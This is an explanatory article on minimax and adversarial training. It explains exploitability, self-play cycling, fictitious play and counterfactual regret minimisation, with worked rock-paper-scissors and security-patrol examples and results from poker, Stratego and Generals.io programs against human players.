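# Policies trained against adversarial opponents, and how they perform against people and other imperfect opponents

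## What training against an adversary assumes about the opponent

Adversarial training teaches a computer program to act by setting it against a second program that is rewarded whenever the first one fails. Researchers have used versions of it on poker and Go programs, simulated robots and, more recently, language models that have to refuse harmful requests. The idea comes from game theory. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side has a way of playing that guarantees it a certain average result, whatever the other side does. A program trained against a strong enough simulated adversary should end up playing in roughly that way. This may not be a good way to play against a person, because the proof holds only under certain conditions and the result it guarantees may be modest.

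### The minimax objective

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its action in each situation. *Reinforcement learning* finds a good policy by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward, and the learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as the single-agent problem, in which any other agents are part of the environment. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this treats the other agents' behaviour as fixed, and instead studied two agents with directly opposed goals. In the simple game Littman used as a test, the best policy required the agent to randomise its actions.

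Littman's case is a *two-player zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Write u(π, σ) for the average payoff to the first player when that player uses policy π and the opponent uses policy σ. The opponent then receives −u(π, σ). The *best response* to a given, fixed σ is the policy π that scores highest against it. Someone who does not know σ, and wants a policy that is safe against all of them, can solve this problem instead:

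max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ)

For each candidate π, find the opponent that hurts it most, then pick the candidate whose worst result is best. The solution, π*, is the *minimax policy*, and the payoff v that it secures is the *value* of the game. The guarantee takes one line. For any opponent σ at all,

u(π*, σ) ≥ min over σ′ of u(π*, σ′) = v

The minimum is taken over a set of opponents that includes the actual opponent σ, so the minimax policy π* averages at least v against σ. This holds regardless of σ's skill or goals, and whether or not σ has studied π*, so it applies equally to a champion, a beginner or a player who chooses moves by flipping a coin.

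By von Neumann's theorem, the opponent also has a policy that limits the first player to exactly v. Two such policies together form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) shows that in a zero-sum game, any minimax policy for one side forms an equilibrium with any minimax policy for the other, so a player does not need to guess which equilibrium the opponent has chosen.

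Real training only approximates π*, and *exploitability* measures how far off a policy is. It is the amount by which the policy's average payoff falls below the value of the game, v, when the opponent plays the best response to it. Exploitability is zero for a minimax policy and positive for any other. A policy with exploitability e still averages at least v − e against every opponent, so a small exploitability lowers the guaranteed payoff only slightly.

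### Rock-paper-scissors with numbers

If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, and the only equilibrium is for each player to choose each of the three actions with probability 1/3.

Against an opponent who plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, for an average of 0.25 per round. Always playing rock earns 0 and always playing scissors earns −0.25, so always-paper is the best response. The equilibrium policy plays each action a third of the time, so it earns the average of the three payoffs, which is 0. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, always-paper loses 1 in every round, the most that the rules allow, while the equilibrium policy still earns 0. The exploitability of always-paper is 1, and that of the equilibrium policy is 0.

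Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, measured how well different strategies do against fallible opponents. They collected 43 hand-written bots from two competitions in the early 2000s, some of them deliberately weak, and had them play matches of 1,000 rounds. Uniformly random play averaged 0 points per match. Always playing rock lost an average of about 610 points per match, and lost all 1,000 to at least one bot. The best bot, Greenberg, which predicts the opponent's next action from the history of the match, averaged about 288. No other bot took more than about 4 points from Greenberg, although an opponent built to beat it might well do better. Standard reinforcement-learning agents that practised only against copies of themselves scored at most 18 points per match against the bots, while an agent that trained against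 the bots scored 258.

In rock-paper-scissors, an extreme case, the equilibrium policy earns exactly the value of the game against everyone, even a player who throws only rock. In many other games a minimax policy does gain from some blunders, but the objective doesn't reward a policy for this. In one of Moon's examples, the first player picks one of two rows and the second player picks one of three columns. The payoffs to the first player are 1, 0 and 1/4 in the top row, and 0, 1 and 1/4 in the bottom row. A careful second player always picks the third column, so the value is 1/4, and the first player secures it by choosing the top row with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4. The minimax objective therefore ranks playing the top row three quarters of the time equal to playing it one quarter of the time, but if the second player mistakenly picks the first column, the first policy earns 3/4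 and the second only 1/4.

### Why self-play can go in circles

Solving for π* directly is infeasible in a large game, so developers usually try to approximate it through *self-play*, which trains a policy against copies or earlier versions of itself. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that a policy learns almost nothing from further wins against an opponent it already beats easily, and that self-play always supplies an opponent of about the right strength.

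The same paper points out that self-play against the latest copy assumes that a policy which beats its immediate predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a *transitive* game, where every policy has a rating and the difference between two ratings determines the result. Rock-paper-scissors is *non-transitive*, because paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but rock beats scissors. If self-play starts from a policy that always plays rock, and each new policy is the best response to the last one, the sequence runs rock, paper, scissors, rock. After three updates, training is back where it began, even though each new policy always beat the one before it, and every policy along the way had an exploitability of 1.

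Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Most games contain some of each. An agent can thus get stronger during training while also cycling through strategies, and its developers can't tell from a rising win rate against last week's version how much of each is happening.

The oldest repair is *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1949 as a way for a computer to find equilibria, according to the short history in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). In each round, each player chooses the best response to the opponent's whole record so far, instead of to the latest move. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games this works, in the sense that the players' average behaviour approaches equilibrium. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for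 Fictitious Play*, gives the exact course of events in rock-paper-scissors when both players break ties in the same fixed order. Each of them plays rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on in ever longer runs. The exploitability of the average follows from the counts:

| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
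| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 |

In fictitious play, only the average of the policies approaches equilibrium. In any single round each player still plays pure rock, pure paper or pure scissors, so a developer who released the final version instead of the average would release a policy with an exploitability of 1. Policies can also keep cycling under learning methods that don't use exact best responses. In *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) studied gradient descent, which adjusts policies incrementally and is also used to train neural networks, on rock-paper-scissors and larger games of the same kind. When both players start from the same point and take large enough steps of fixed size, their policies keep cycling while the average over time approaches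 equilibrium.

Modern systems therefore need some way to remember past play. In one method Murphy describes, the agent learns best responses and also a second policy that imitates its own average behaviour. Another method, *population training*, trains an agent against many different opponents instead of one. In the version Murphy works through, each player keeps a growing set of policies. In each generation, the players compute an equilibrium mixture over the current sets, and each adds to its own set a best response to the other's mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player starts with only rock and the other with only paper, both have all three actions by the fifth generation and mix them equally.

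Fictitious play can take a very long time to approach equilibrium. In the table, a hundred times as many rounds reduce exploitability tenfold. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play does at least this well in every zero-sum game. Wang refuted the conjecture with a game of ten actions per player in which the distance from equilibrium shrinks only with the cube root of the number of rounds. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) construct, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game in which the distance shrinks with the k-th root. Their game for k = 8 has 76 actions per player, and a tenfold improvement in it takes about 100 million times as many rounds. They built these games to be hard, so the numbers don't predict how long training takes in poker or Go. But long training is not by itself a reason to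 think that a policy is near equilibrium.

### When the guarantee covers a real opponent

For the guarantee to protect a policy against the people and programs it meets in use, three conditions have to hold.

Training must have come close to equilibrium. This is hard to check, because measuring exploitability exactly requires an exact best response. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that computing one is feasible in some small games but not in Go, which has around 10^172 possible states. Developers can instead train an attacker against the finished policy and see how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack proves that the policy has a weakness, but an attack can also fail just because the attacker was poor. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* that retraining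 a policy against one particular attacker to patch a weakness can make it overfit to that attacker and do worse against others.

The simulated opponent must also have had every option that the real one has. The minimum in the guarantee is taken over the opponents allowed in training, so the guarantee doesn't cover any others. Suppose a developer trains a rock-paper-scissors policy against an adversary that, by mistake, can play only rock and paper. The minimax policy for this smaller game plays paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, which earns an average of 1/3 of a point per round against any mixture of rock and paper. Training could reach this policy exactly, and every test with the simulated adversary would confirm the figure. But a real opponent who played scissors every round would take an average of 2/3 of a point per round from it.

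Finally, the game has to be two-player and zero-sum. Every game has a max-min floor, but in other games it can be far below what the players could have had, and equilibrium policies no longer guarantee it. Murphy's example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can stay on course or leave the road. Each gets 6 if both leave and 0 if both stay and crash. If only one leaves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. A driver who plans for the worst leaves, and is sure of only 2. Chicken also lacks the interchangeability that Moon describes for zero-sum games. Each of the two outcomes in which one driver stays and the other leaves is an equilibrium, but a policy that learned to stay in one will crash into a policy that learned to stay in the other.

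Averaging over past opponents can also fail when a game is not zero-sum. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found such a game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play cycles forever. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) reports that when fictitious play was rerun from Shapley's starting moves, one player's average after 100,000 rounds was still 31%, 60% and 9% over the three actions, very far from equilibrium.

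A developer can make any situation zero-sum during training by rewarding the other agent for the policy's failures. Liu and colleagues do this and observe that it works whatever the original relationship between the two agents was. The zero-sum assumption fits an attacker who has hijacked the other agent, but it is false for a colleague or a customer, and the policy cannot learn this from its training.

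Max-min training has two drawbacks even when all three conditions hold. The first is that the policy gains less than it could against weak opponents. The max-min objective ignores what an opponent is likely to do, so the policy has no reason to learn, for example, that people favour rock in rock-paper-scissors. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, call equilibrium play potentially "overly conservative" for this reason. Some methods exploit an opponent's habits while staying close to equilibrium.

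The other drawback is that the policy treats harmless behaviour as hostile. During training, the adversary usually made odd moves because they had worked. A person may make the same moves out of clumsiness or habit, and the policy will respond as if to an attack, even when that lowers its reward. How much this matters depends on how common attacks are. Liu and colleagues model this by having the other agent follow its ordinary policy with probability 1 − ε and the attacker's policy with probability ε at each step. If the ordinary policy is the rock-lover from earlier, always playing paper earns at least 0.25(1 − ε) − ε per round, which is above zero as long as ε is below 20%. If one round in twenty is hostile, it earns at least 0.19. A policy trained on the assumption that ε is 1 plays the equilibrium and earns 0 however often the opponent is hostile.

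## Poker and Stratego programs against professional players

The minimax guarantee comes closer to holding in two-player poker than in any other popular game. Whatever one player wins, the other loses, the rules define every legal move, and since 2007 researchers have had a self-play method that provably approaches equilibrium. Programs built on this method have beaten professionals by wide margins. But some leading programs of the 2010s had huge weaknesses that a well-informed opponent could exploit, and equilibrium play wins far less from weak players than a strategy that targets their mistakes could.

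The main test has been heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, up to five shared cards are dealt face up, and there are four rounds of betting, in which players can bet up to all their chips. One player must start each hand with a fixed bet called the big blind. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizeable margin, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

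### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The method starts from a rule called *regret matching*. After each round, the player calculates the *regret* for each action, which is how much more that action would have scored than the one the player chose, given the opponent's move. The player keeps a running total of regret for each action and chooses the next action with probability proportional to its total, treating negative totals as zero.

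*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) works through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors. A player throws rock and loses to paper, for a score of −1. Paper would have tied, which is 1 better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are now 0, 1 and 2, so in the next round the player throws paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the player then throws scissors and loses to rock, rock would have been 1 better and paper 2 better, so the totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

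An opponent who kept the same totals could predict these swings and profit from them, so the policy of any single round isn't safe. The average over many rounds of self-play is safe, for a reason that takes a few lines. Let two players use the rule against each other. Write π̄ and σ̄ for their average policies and ū for the first player's average payoff. Each player's average regret is the amount per round that the best single policy would have added in hindsight:

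r₁ = max over π of u(π, σ̄) − ū

r₂ = ū − min over σ of u(π̄, σ)

The two players' payoffs are exact opposites, so ū cancels when the regrets are added. Adding and subtracting the value of the game, v, then gives

r₁ + r₂ = [max over π of u(π, σ̄) − v] + [v − min over σ of u(π̄, σ)]

The bracketed terms are the exploitabilities of σ̄ and π̄. Neither can be negative, so if each player's average regret is at most ε, both exploitabilities are at most 2ε. Regret matching shrinks average regret at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, up to a constant that depends on the game. Karlin conjectured the same rate for fictitious play, but for regret matching it holds in every two-player zero-sum game.

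A poker policy has to set probabilities for every combination of private cards, shared cards and betting so far. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which keeps separate regret totals for each of these decision points. It weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's play would be to lead there if the player were trying to reach that point. They showed that minimising these local regrets also minimises the regret for the whole game. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), describe a version that samples hands instead of going through the entire game each time:

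1. All players start by acting at random.
2. The program simulates a hand with the current policies and picks one player to update.
3. It goes back through that player's decisions and plays out the alternatives. It can do this because it knows every player's current policy.
4. For each action, it adds to the running total the difference between what the action would have earned and what the player earned on average.
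5. It makes actions with higher totals more likely, then repeats the process for another player.

After many repetitions, the average policy is the one to use. No human play enters at any step.

Heads-up limit hold'em, which restricts bet sizes, has about 10^14 decision points, and the program Cepheus essentially solved it in 2015. The no-limit game has more than 10^160, so for years developers solved a much smaller *abstraction* of it, which treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. During play, their programs rounded the opponent's actual bet to one of those sizes. Claudico, a program of this kind, lost to a team of professionals by 91 milli-big-blinds (mbb) per hand in 2015.

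### The matches against professionals

Three later programs, DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, won their matches against professionals. The University of Alberta and two Czech universities developed DeepStack. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University developed Libratus and then Pluribus, which plays six-player poker.

| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Program's margin (mbb per hand) | Significance |
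|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (2016) | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 492 | over 4 standard deviations from zero |
| Libratus (2017) | 4 heads-up specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus (2019) | 5 professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | 48 | p = 0.028 |
| Pluribus (2019) | 1 professional at a time against 5 copies, 2 in all | 10,000 | 32 | p = 0.014 |

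DeepStack computes its strategy during play instead of storing a complete policy in advance. At every decision, it runs counterfactual regret minimisation on the next part of the hand and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the rest. Moravčík and colleagues prove that its exploitability stays below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the network's error, T is the number of repetitions, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considered only a few bet sizes at each step, and the researchers acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not apply.

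After a correction for luck in the cards, DeepStack's margin was 486 mbb per hand, more than 20 standard deviations from zero. Only 11 of the 33 professionals finished the requested 3,000 hands, and only the top three finishers earned prizes. Against those 11 the margin was 394 mbb, and DeepStack beat 10 of them by a statistically significant amount. Two of the 11 lost about 1,000 mbb per hand, more than if they had folded every time. DeepStack did not try to find its opponents' weaknesses. Equilibrium play only breaks even against a bad rock-paper-scissors player, but a poker player who keeps calling with hopeless cards loses chips to any competent opponent.

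Libratus faced stronger players than DeepStack did. Brown and Sandholm (2017) point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus's four opponents specialised in the two-player game, unlike DeepStack's. The four shared a $200,000 prize pool, most of it divided according to their results, and Libratus beat each of them over 20 days.

Libratus played the early betting rounds from a precomputed policy and worked out a more detailed one for the later rounds during the hand. Earlier programs had also refined their play during a hand, but they assumed that the opponent was following the precomputed policy. An opponent can exploit this by playing differently. Brown and Sandholm compared refinement methods on small poker games in which they could calculate exploitability exactly. Unsafe refinement, which makes that assumption, did very well in one game but in another made the program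 far more exploitable than no refinement. Safe refinement, which ensures that no opponent policy does better than it could have without refinement, cut exploitability by more than three quarters in every game. In the match, Libratus still used the unsafe method once per hand, on first reaching the third betting round, because it often works well in practice.

Libratus also learned from its opponents, but only to repair its own play. The four professionals were searching for gaps in its strategy, and their bets revealed where those gaps were. Each night, Libratus took the opening-round bet sizes that they had used most and that its abstraction covered worst, and computed proper replies to some of them.

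Pluribus had no guarantee of this kind. The proof above requires two players with exactly opposite payoffs, and with six players counterfactual regret minimisation may not reach an equilibrium. Even an equilibrium might not help much with more than two players, because policies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined, as in Chicken, and opponents can collude.

Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed only to build a program that beats people. When Pluribus looks ahead, it assumes every player can choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the precomputed policy and three versions of it, which lean towards folding, calling and raising respectively. An unbalanced plan scores poorly in this search because an opponent can switch to the style that exploits it.

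The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. Its 48 mbb margin has a standard error of 25. In the matches between one professional and five copies of Pluribus, it beat Darren Elias by a statistically significant 40 mbb, but its 25 mbb lead over Chris Ferguson could have been luck (p = 0.107). In the matches with five professionals at the table, they played under aliases and did not know who else was taking part. This would have made collusion hard, so the experiment hardly tested Pluribus's vulnerability to it, a weakness specific to games with more than two players.

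### Exploitable programs that still win

A program can beat strong players and still be far from equilibrium. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, showed how far with an attacker they call *local best response*. The attacker has access to the program's action probabilities for each of the 1,326 possible private hands. It starts by treating every hand that its own cards allow as equally likely. After each action by the program, it uses Bayes' rule to make hands with which the program would rarely have acted that way less likely. It then estimates what each of its options would earn if either the program folded at once or both players stopped raising until the end of the hand, and chooses the option with the highest estimate.

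The attacker's play is crude because it looks only one action ahead, but it follows the rules of poker, so its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Lisý and Bowling tested it against four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. It won 4,020 mbb per hand from Slumbot, 3,302 from Act1 and more than 4,700 from each of two older programs. Each program would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand.

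This did not show in the competition results, where fewer than 24 mbb per hand had separated the top three programs in their matches with each other. Slumbot had even beaten Act1, which was less exploitable. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, had found the same mismatch in limit hold'em, where they could compute exploitability exactly. Across more than three dozen policies, the less exploitable ones did not always do better in tournaments.

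Most of the weakness came from treating different hands as identical. Another test program distinguished every hand but modeled only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in. The attacker lost 536 mbb per hand when it used only those two sizes, but won 2,403 when it could choose from 56 sizes, including all-in. The program had the same problem as a rock-paper-scissors policy whose training opponent could never throw scissors.

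This program also shows why a failed attack proves little about exploitability. When bets were limited to the two familiar sizes, an exact best response would have won 90 mbb per hand against it, but the attacker lost heavily. DeepStack beat the same attacker by at least 350 mbb per hand in every setting that Moravčík and colleagues tried. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the gross weaknesses of the competition programs, but its exact exploitability is unknown.

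Lisý and Bowling report no matches between the competition programs and people. Other results suggest that people would have found only a small part of the weakness. In limit hold'em, Polaris beat professionals in 2008, seven years before Cepheus came close to an exact solution. Claudico, which used the same kind of abstraction as the competition programs, lost to professionals by only 91 mbb, whereas local best response wins thousands from programs of that type.

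The likely reason is that people have much less information than the attacker. A professional sees the program's cards only in hands that go to a showdown, has a few thousand hands to learn from, and cannot update the probabilities of the program's 1,326 possible hands after each bet. A match result therefore reflects only the weaknesses that particular players found in a few weeks, whereas exploitability measures how much a fully informed opponent could win. A developer who relies on match results is assuming that future opponents won't know much more about the program. This may be reasonable for an exhibition match, but less so for a program that anyone can download and study.

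### Stratego

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. The methods behind DeepStack and Libratus need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which makes them impractical for Stratego. DeepMind's program DeepNash, published in 2022, used self-play reinforcement learning instead. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the industrial effort to master Stratego took dozens of researchers several years and millions of dollars' worth of computing, and that the best human players were still stronger.

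Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train and is the first to play Stratego at a superhuman level. It also learns by self-play. Early in training, its policy changes in large steps under strong *regularisation*, a penalty that discourages extreme choices. Both the steps and the penalty shrink as training goes on, which damps the cycling that self-play tends to produce in games with hidden information. During a game, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and Ataraxos tests candidate moves against those predictions.

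Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion with more titles than any other player. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. If the games had been independent, an equally matched player would have had a chance below 0.03% of doing this well. Sokota and colleagues designed the series to give Niemeijer a chance to find weaknesses. They spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare between them, and told him that the program would not adapt to him. He also earned extra money for every win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people attending the event.

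For a game this large, playing against a determined expert with time to prepare is one of the better tests of exploitability available. The test is still limited, because one person can't experiment much in 20 games and Niemeijer had no access to the program's probabilities.

Self-play has since worked in a faster game with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a real-time strategy game, rewarding it only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest version. As with fictitious play and regret matching, the final state of self-play was not the best one to use, although those methods average policies rather than parameters.

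### What equilibrium play gives up

None of these programs tried to exploit the people it played, with a minor exception in how Libratus handled some bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm explain this choice in their Libratus paper by noting that a program usually becomes exploitable itself when it departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent.

Exploiting an opponent's mistakes exposes a policy to losses, which are easy to calculate in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and the opponent throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A policy that plays always-paper with probability p and the equilibrium otherwise gains an average of 0.25p per round. If the opponent switches to always throwing scissors, the policy loses an average of p per round, so it risks four points for each point it expects to gain.

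A policy can do better by using a model of its opponent. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced the *restricted Nash response*, which takes such a model and a number q between 0 and 1 for how far to trust it. The program then solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability q and can otherwise play whatever hurts the program most. The program cannot tell which the opponent is doing. At q = 0 the solution is an equilibrium policy, and at q = 1 it is a best response to the model.

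For the rock-lover, the solution is the equilibrium when q is below 2/3 and always-paper when q is above 8/9. In between, it is a policy that never throws scissors:

| Policy | Rock, paper, scissors | Gain against the rock-lover | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple mixture, p = 1/3 | 2/9, 5/9, 2/9 | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| Restricted Nash response, q = 0.75 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
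| Always-paper | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

The restricted Nash response gains twice as much as the simple mixture for the same risk. It adds paper by playing less scissors, the worst action against the rock-lover, and leaves rock unchanged, while the mixture reduces rock and scissors equally. Johanson and colleagues prove that, in general, no policy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model.

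They also measured how much less equilibrium play wins in limit hold'em than play tailored to the opponent. For each of seven programs, they built an approximate best response and compared its winnings against that program with those of a near-equilibrium program. The results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand. As before, a player who always folds loses 750.

| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program's winnings | Winnings of the best response to this opponent | The same best response's average against all eight programs |
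|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −14 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −11 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 3 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 2 |

Against A60, a failed experiment with glaring faults, the near-equilibrium program won only about 4% as much as the best response to A60. But it lost to none of the eight programs, which included itself, and averaged 56 against them. The best response to A60 lost at least 305 per hand to every program except A60.

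Restricted Nash responses avoid most of this trade-off. Johanson and colleagues varied q against models of PsOpti4 and A80 and plotted each response's winnings against its exploitability. A full best response was itself exploitable for several thousand per hand. A response slightly short of that was much less exploitable and won only a little less. The same happens in rock-paper-scissors, where switching from always playing paper to the restricted response gives up a third of the gain and removes two thirds of the worst-case loss.

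*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) summarises Ganzfried and Sandholm's method for exploiting an opponent without risking the guarantee. The program tracks how much it has gained from the opponent's mistakes and never risks more than that. If the opponent's bad calls have given it an expected profit of two big blinds, it can try a policy that would lose up to two big blinds in the worst case and still expect to finish with at least the value of the game. The method works only in games where equilibrium play profits from mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors it never does, so the program would have no gains to risk.

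All of these methods require information about how the opponent plays, which is hard to get for a person. Johanson and colleagues typically used 5 million hands to model each program, while DeepStack's opponents played at most 3,000 hands each. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm judged that, outside small games, exploitation methods still needed too many hands to compete with people's ability to adapt.

Wu and colleagues studied how to train a program that has only a limited record of its opponent's play. Their method assumes that the opponent will act as recorded in situations the record covers and will choose the actions most harmful to the program everywhere else. In a simulated football game, a policy trained instead as a best response to a model imitating the record kept improving against the model but got worse against the real opponent, because the model was wrong about situations missing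 from the record.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, used population training instead. Their poker program reads the earlier hands of a match and trains against a varied pool of weak opponents. It learned to exploit weak players, including kinds it had not met in training, and did no worse than before against equilibrium opponents. The last result is limited evidence that the program is hard to exploit, because an equilibrium opponent does not look for weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper breaks even against an equilibrium player, but it is as exploitable as a policy can be. *StratFormer* (2026), which also studies adaptation to opponents, measures exploitability directly in a game with 936 decision points, which is small enough to compute exact best responses.

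## Security patrols against human attackers

Security researchers have collected more data on people's mistakes than a poker program can get from a human opponent. They have paid hundreds of people to play the attacker in short games, and measured how much a defender gains by planning for human error. This work grew out of real patrol scheduling at places such as Los Angeles International Airport, which in August 2007 began using ARMOR, a program that randomises where security staff patrol and assumes that an attacker will always choose the best target. In most of the experiments, patrols planned on that assumption did worse against people than patrols planned for an attacker who makes mistakes.

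Researchers compute these patrols by solving an optimisation problem, usually without self-play. The results are still relevant to trained policies, because a patrol schedule is also a policy, and the computation directly gives the policy that successful training against the same simulated attacker would approach. If two computed patrols perform differently against people, the cause is the assumptions about the attacker used to compute them, whereas with two trained policies, poor training of one could also be the cause.

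Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, trained a neural network on 5,000 examples per game to predict how a patrol would fare against a simulated attacker with human-like biases. They then used the network to search for good patrols. These patrols did better against such attackers than patrols computed for a perfect attacker. The network's predictions became less accurate as the number of targets grew. The study had no human participants.

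### A patrol that the attacker can watch

In a *Stackelberg security game*, a defender has too few guards for all the targets, and an attacker picks one target. The defender moves first by committing to a *coverage* for each target, the probability that a guard will be there. The attacker can watch for long enough to learn these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on the day. If a target's coverage is x, attacking it gives the attacker an average of

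x × (penalty if caught) + (1 − x) × (reward if not caught)

The defender's average has the same form, with the defender's own payoffs.

Suppose one guard protects a cash office and a control room. The attacker wants the cash more, but damage to the control room harms the defender more.

| Target | Attacker's payoff if not caught | Defender's payoff if not caught | Attacker's payoff if caught | Defender's payoff if caught |
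|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash office | 5 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Control room | 1 | −5 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the guard is at the cash office with probability x and at the control room otherwise. The attacker's average payoff is 5 − 6x at the cash office and −1 + 2x at the control room, so a perfect attacker prefers the cash office as long as x is below 75%. The defender's average payoff is −3 + 4x when the attacker chooses the cash office, so the defender wants x as high as possible without driving the attacker to the control room. The best patrol against a perfect attacker is therefore x = 75%, where the two targets are equally attractive. The standard solution, the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, assumes that the attacker breaks this tie in the defender's favour and attacks the cash office, which gives the defender an average of 0.

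The usual defence of this assumption is that the defender can break the tie with almost no loss. At x = 74%, a perfect attacker strictly prefers the cash office and the defender averages −0.04. But an attacker does only 0.08 worse by choosing the control room, a difference that a person could easily miss, and the defender then loses 3.44 on average.

Because the attacker has their own goals, a clumsy attacker can do more damage here than a perfect one. This could not happen in heads-up poker, where a perfect opponent is also the most harmful one. Only the max-min patrol has a useful guarantee against every attacker. It puts the guard at the cash office 40% of the time and averages −1.4 for the defender whichever target the attacker picks. Training against an attacker rewarded for the defender's losses would approach this patrol. Training against a skilled attacker who pursues their own payoffs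 would approach the 75% patrol, which has no such guarantee.

### Three ways to plan for human error

The *quantal response* model assumes that people usually choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If U(t) is the attacker's average payoff from target t, the probability of an attack on t is

exp(λ × U(t)) / sum over all targets k of exp(λ × U(k))

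At λ = 0 the attacker chooses a target at random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best one. Lowering λ is one way to weaken a simulated adversary, and developers of robot policies use others. With λ = 1 and the guard at the cash office 57% of the time, the attacker's average payoff is 1.58 at the cash office and 0.14 at the control room. The attacker is then exp(1.44), or about 4.2, times as likely to choose the cash office, which receives 81% of attacks.

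The best patrol in the example moves towards the control room as λ falls:

| λ | Best share of time at the cash office | Defender's average with that patrol | Defender's average with the 75% patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect attacker | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 70% | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| 3 | 64% | −0.60 | −1.75 |
| 1 | 57% | −1.05 | −1.75 |
| 0.3 | 49% | −1.35 | −1.75 |
| 0.1 | 32% | −1.39 | −1.75 |
| 0 | 0% | −1.00 | −1.75 |

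The last column is constant because the 75% patrol makes the targets equally attractive to the attacker, and a quantal attacker splits evenly between such targets at every λ. The max-min patrol, which scores −1.40, would do better than the 75% patrol against every attacker in the table except the perfect one.

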